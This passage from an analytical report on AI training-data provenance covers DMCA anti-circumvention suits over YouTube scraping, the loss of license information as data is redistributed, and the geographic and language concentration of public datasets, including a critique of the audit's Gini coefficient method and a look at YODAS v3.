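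Later suits rely on section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Congress compared such circumvention to "breaking into a locked room". Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* counts more than twenty such suits over YouTube videos and other web data by May 2026. Ted Entertainment, which makes YouTube videos, brought six of them, against Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, Amazon seek dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA anti-circumvention cases* (2026).

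These suits turn on whether YouTube's technology controls access to videos or only copying. The law bans selling tools that defeat either kind of control, but using them is illegal only against access controls (Loeb & Loeb, *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc*, 2026). The record labels allege that YouTube's "rolling cipher", an encryption measure, controls access to its content and hinders outside services (Hellerstein, 2026). Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, so the defendants argue that the cipher prevents only copying. Apple makes this argument in the motion described in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026).

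So far, several judges have let the claims proceed:

- In April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports, Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed Sony's claim against Udio, a company whose AI generates music.
- In August, Judge Saylor, in *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026), let record labels add a circumvention claim to their suit against Suno, another music generator.
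- Later that month a federal judge ruled that Snap must face creators' claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- On October 9, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Ted Entertainment's suit against Apple can go ahead, as MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports. The suit alleges that Apple scraped videos to train models that turn text into video.
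- A California judge refused to dismiss the suit against ByteDance, finding it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
- A New York judge likewise refused to dismiss a suit against Runway, which makes a video generator, as Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports.

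Nvidia asked for a dismissal in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026), and Ted Entertainment answered a similar request from OpenAI in August with its *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. No judge in these cases has yet found that a company circumvented an access control. In April, Whitford (2026) noted in *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* that a pending appeal could help settle whether such claims apply to web scraping.

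In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein reached the opposite result for websites without such technology. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, and Stein held that crawling a site against these instructions is not circumvention. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this the first such decision in AI copyright litigation. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) notes that the publisher's claims for contributory infringement and for removal of copyright information survived.

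Under these early rulings, a technical barrier has more legal force than a written request to stay out. The audit's "source closed" label covers any source that forbids crawling, whether or not it has such a barrier. If the rulings are upheld on appeal, the restrictions on YouTube data will have more legal force than many of the others, because of YouTube's cipher rather than the terms that the auditors recorded.

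A developer who downloads a speech dataset as audio files doesn't have to get past YouTube's cipher, although copyright claims over the recordings remain possible. But many video datasets are only lists of links, so developers who use them have to fetch the videos from YouTube.

### Later audits of licenses

An audit begins to go out of date as soon as someone repackages the data. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) at LG AI Research agree with the Data Provenance Initiative that a dataset's license alone can't establish its legal risk. They argue that someone also has to trace how the data has been redistributed, and that this takes more precision and speed than human experts can manage at scale. They propose using AI agents to do the tracing.

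Two audits from 2026 trace licenses from datasets to the models trained on them and the applications built on those models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that permissive licenses, which impose few obligations, keep their category from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Each category of license with more obligations does so in less than 7%. For example, a developer may train a model on a dataset whose license requires derivatives to keep the same license, then release the model under the permissive MIT license. Licenses written for machine learning, which can forbid uses such as surveillance, carry over from model to application in only 4.2% of cases.

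If developers put a permissive license on nearly everything they release, permissive data will keep its category without anyone checking, so the 95.1% shouldn't be read as evidence that people take care with permissive licenses. The low survival rate of stricter licenses is more informative about that. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that publishers state each training dataset's license on the model's page, and that owners who need their conditions respected use contracts or control who can download the data.

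*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked whether releases include the license text and any required notices, which even permissive licenses call for. It found both in 74.2% of applications on GitHub but in only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models on Hugging Face. It suggests that platform design is partly responsible, because Hugging Face treats a license mainly as a label to select, whereas programmers usually include a license file with their code. Datasets without these files aren't necessarily off limits, since a missing file is a much smaller problem than missing permission.

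The figures from 2026 support the 2023 text audit's finding that license information gets lost or altered as data changes hands. They don't test the newer audit's 99.8% figure for text, because they measure what happens to licenses, not what websites and AI companies allow. Testing that figure would require counting how many tokens in each dataset come from each restricted source.

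## Which countries and languages the datasets represent

To measure which parts of the world build public AI data, Longpre and colleagues recorded the organizations behind each dataset and the country where each organization has its headquarters. For text and speech, they also recorded the languages. They found creators in 67 countries and data in 608 languages, but concluded that representation had stayed "western-centric" for over a decade.

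The country figures are based on who built each dataset, not on who speaks or appears in it. A linguist at the University of Oulu in Finland compiled CoNASE from recordings of North Americans, so all its hours count as European. HD-VILA-100M comes from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing but draws only on videos with English transcripts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their information about who the developers are is incomplete, sometimes for privacy reasons.

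### Creators by continent

Each cell in the table shows a continent's percentage by count first, then its percentage of tokens or hours.

| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 61.5 / 38.4 | 30.4 / 42.4 | 48.0 / 38.2 |
| Europe | 24.0 / 55.4 | 30.4 / 18.8 | 24.4 / 22.0 |
| Asia | 13.4 / 6.1 | 35.7 / 38.8 | 25.2 / 23.1 |
| Oceania | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 16.7 |
| Africa | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
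| South America | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.6 / 0.1 |

The text data is Western-centric. North American and European organizations account for more than 85% of the datasets and 93% of the tokens. Europe accounts for 24% of the datasets but 55% of the tokens, so a few very large European collections must supply much of the text.

The label fits speech less well. North America and Europe together have 61% of the hours, but Asia has more datasets than either. Asia's 39% of the hours depends mainly on YODAS. The paper that introduced it (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) lists authors at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and at two universities in Tokyo. The audit counts a dataset in full for each continent where it has creators, so the hours in YODAS count toward both North America and Asia. Without YODAS, Asia's share would fall to about a fifth, and the Western share would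 rise to about 80%.

Longpre and colleagues write that Chinese, Indian, Russian and Saudi Arabian creators drive much of Asia's contribution. That may be true by number of datasets, but Japan contributes far more hours of speech, because YODAS alone makes up about four-fifths of the Asian total.

The errors in the recorded hours distort the regional shares for video. Oceania's 16.7% comes from a single dataset, VidProM, whose two authors worked at the University of Technology Sydney and Zhejiang University in China. VidProM's minutes were counted as hours, and correcting this reduces Oceania's share to below 1%.

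Once the hours for HD-VILA-100M are corrected, the regional shares of video depend heavily on whether the dataset counts as Asian or American, because its makers worked in Beijing for a company headquartered near Seattle. North American and European organizations hold about 65% of the corrected video hours if it counts as Asian, close to the published 60%, and about 96% if it counts as American. Both estimates were calculated backward from the published percentages and include corrections for HVU and OpenVid-1M.

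By contrast, none of the corrections changes the finding that organizations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the tokens or hours in every modality. African organizations have four speech entries (3.6%), but African speech datasets are small. AfriSpeech-200, for example, has 200 hours from 14 organizations.

The audit may have undercounted African text datasets, because none of the regional catalogs the auditors searched focused on African languages. An extra search for missing languages, like the one they made for speech, might have found more African datasets, though these probably wouldn't have added enough tokens to matter in the total.

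### Universities and companies

Universities and other academic organizations account for 16% of the recorded releases in text, 47% in speech and 71% in video. In text, no type of organization accounts for more than 17%, and research nonprofits, industry labs, corporations and startups all have substantial shares.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that privacy and similar obstacles may keep companies from releasing speech and video. Another possible explanation is that the selection rules admitted any published video dataset, and academics have more reason than companies to publish. The text search focused on popular downloads and open models, which favors companies and startups. The 71% figure is therefore good evidence about published video datasets, but it does little to show that companies are less willing to share video than text.

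### How the Gini coefficient works

To measure concentration across countries, Longpre and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when every country has the same share and approaches 1 when one country has everything. If there are n countries and country i has xᵢ datasets, the formula is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of countries, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales the result by the number of countries and the total number of datasets. The audit's values for creators' countries are 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video.

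The coefficient depends on whether the calculation includes countries with no datasets. Suppose two countries have 10 datasets each, and a third then releases its first. If countries with no datasets are left out, the coefficient starts at 0 because the two countries have equal shares. After the third country joins, the differences add up to 36 and the denominator is 2 × 3 × 21 = 126, so the coefficient rises to 0.29, which indicates more inequality. If the third country is counted as a zero from the start, the coefficient falls from 40/120, or 0.33, to 0.29, which indicates less inequality.

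Longpre and colleagues don't state which rule they used, but the video coefficient suggests that they ignored absent countries. Video creators come from only 23 of the 67 countries. The published value is 0.74, whereas counting the other 44 countries as zeros would give at least about 0.78, even if the countries within each continent had equal shares.

Under that rule, a country that releases one small dataset usually raises the coefficient, even though the data now comes from more places. The rule also weakens comparisons between modalities, because the text sample has about five times as many creators as the video sample, and a larger sample will include more countries that appear once or twice. Part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.74 may therefore come from the size of the text sample.

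The coefficient also gives every country equal weight, whatever its population. It would reach 0 only if Iceland released as many datasets as India, which would not be a fair distribution. Longpre and colleagues don't say what a fair score would be, and use the coefficient to compare modalities and years.

### Whether concentration has changed since 2013

The number of countries and languages represented has risen every year, but the Gini coefficients have mostly stayed above 0.7. New datasets also keep appearing for the established countries and languages, so the newcomers' relative share stays small. Longpre and colleagues therefore call the growing number of countries "an illusion of progress".

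The authors argue that the rising totals are weak evidence of progress because they are cumulative. A country stays in the count once it has released one dataset, so the total can never fall. It would keep rising even if nearly all new datasets came from the United States.

A flat Gini coefficient is also weaker evidence of unchanged inequality than it seems, because dozens of countries joined over the period. If newcomers tend to raise the coefficient, shares among the established countries could have been becoming more equal. The share held by the largest country, or the largest five, would be easier to interpret because a newcomer can only lower it.

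Video was the only modality in which creators became more evenly spread across countries, but the change was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance could plausibly explain a change of this size, though the change may still be real, especially since the audit lists only four video datasets from before 2013, with creators in at most five countries.

Five groups are very few for calculating a Gini coefficient. StatsDirect's software guide, *Gini Coefficient of Inequality*, gives an example using infant mortality in five groups. The coefficient is 0.199, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.070 to 0.224 by one method, and StatsDirect warns that there are too few groups for reliable inference. If the video coefficient was as uncertain at the start, only a very large change in it could have been statistically significant.

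The audit shows convincingly that in 2024, dataset creation was geographically concentrated. It is much harder to tell whether it was less concentrated than in 2013, and the abstract's phrase "failed to significantly improve" isn't proof that it stayed the same.

### Languages in text and speech

The text datasets cover 502 languages and the speech datasets cover 260. Together they cover 608, so only 154 languages appear in both. The speech datasets cover fewer languages but more language families, 36 compared with 21 in the text datasets. A language family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes English, Hindi and Russian.

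A few multilingual projects account for much of the growth. Longpre and colleagues name xP3x, Common Voice, the Aya Collection and Flores, and point to jumps in 2019 and 2023. xP3x combines existing datasets in many languages into instructions for training models, and Flores is a set of translated sentences for testing translation systems.

Most other datasets remain monolingual. Of the 54 text collections whose properties the paper lists individually, 38 contain only one language, as do about two-thirds of the speech datasets. This explains how the number of languages can grow without the distribution becoming much more equal. Aya adds one collection to the count for each of its 71 languages, while dozens of English-only collections increase only the count for English.

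Language families in the text datasets became more evenly represented from the period before 2013 to 2024, but individual languages did not. In the speech datasets, neither languages nor language families became more evenly represented over that time.

The timing of the changes is less reliable. Longpre and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the language coefficients to xP3x and Common Voice, and say that both appeared in 2019. But the paper they cite for xP3x dates from 2023, and the audit dates all of Common Voice's languages to its first version, including those added later. Placing later languages in 2019 exaggerates that year's improvement and makes the following years look more stagnant than they were. It doesn't affect a comparison between 2013 and 2024, because the datasets included all these languages by 2024.

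### How much of the data is English

Longpre and colleagues don't report what share of the text tokens or speech hours is in English. "Western-centric" refers mainly to where the creators are located, and a high Gini coefficient shows that some languages dominate but not which ones. The language coefficients appear to reflect how many datasets include a language rather than how much of it they contain. If so, a collection with a few thousand Yoruba sentences counts as much for Yoruba as one with a billion English tokens does for English.

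The list of speech datasets allows a rough estimate of English's share of the hours. CoNASE, People's Speech, GigaSpeech and SPGISpeech contain only English and add up to about 199,000 hours, a quarter of the total. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) note in *YODAS v3* that English often makes up more than half of a speech dataset, and they cite the second version of YODAS as one example. If English also made up half of the version in the audit, English would account for about half of the audit's speech hours. A similar estimate isn't possible for text, because the audit's paper doesn't list the number of tokens in each collection.

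According to Chen and colleagues, companies' internal speech datasets can exceed 10 million hours, more than ten times the audit's speech total. These private datasets may include plenty of speech in languages that are scarce in public data, or they may mostly add more English.

### YODAS v3

Chen and colleagues released YODAS v3, the largest open speech dataset of 2026, with 1.1 million hours in 147 languages. It contains more speech than the whole audit and has a very different mix of languages. English makes up less than 2%. Arabic and Welsh have the most, with about 25,000 hours each, and 73 languages have more than 5,000 hours each.

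The change came from searching YouTube differently. For the previous version, the team used one list of search words from Wikipedia for all languages. Widely used languages such as English dominated the list, so many searches used words from the wrong language. For YODAS v3, the team made a separate list from each language's own Wikipedia and removed very rare words. It also prioritized recent uploads, because YouTube's default ranking risked returning only widely watched videos.

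The language figures may be inaccurate because Chen and colleagues relied on YouTube's language setting for each video. Checking the speech itself would have cost too much at this scale. The 25,000 hours labeled as Welsh is a surprising amount of openly licensed video for a language with fewer than a million speakers, so some of it may be in other languages. The team trained speech recognizers on part of the data with good results, but only in seven widely spoken languages, including English, French and Vietnamese, so those tests can't show whether the Welsh label is accurate.

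Even if many labels are wrong, YODAS v3 shows that a team can greatly change the balance of languages in public speech data by changing how it searches. Longpre and colleagues found that speech data remained concentrated in a few languages, so that concentration needs to be measured again, at least by hours.

The location of dataset creators has changed much less. Chen and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon and three Japanese institutions, so YODAS v3 would again count in full for both North America and Asia. Adding it to the audit's speech data would give each continent roughly 46% or 47% of the hours and reduce Europe's share to about 6%. Africa's share would fall from about 0.1% to less than 0.05%, although the amount of African speech data would stay the same.
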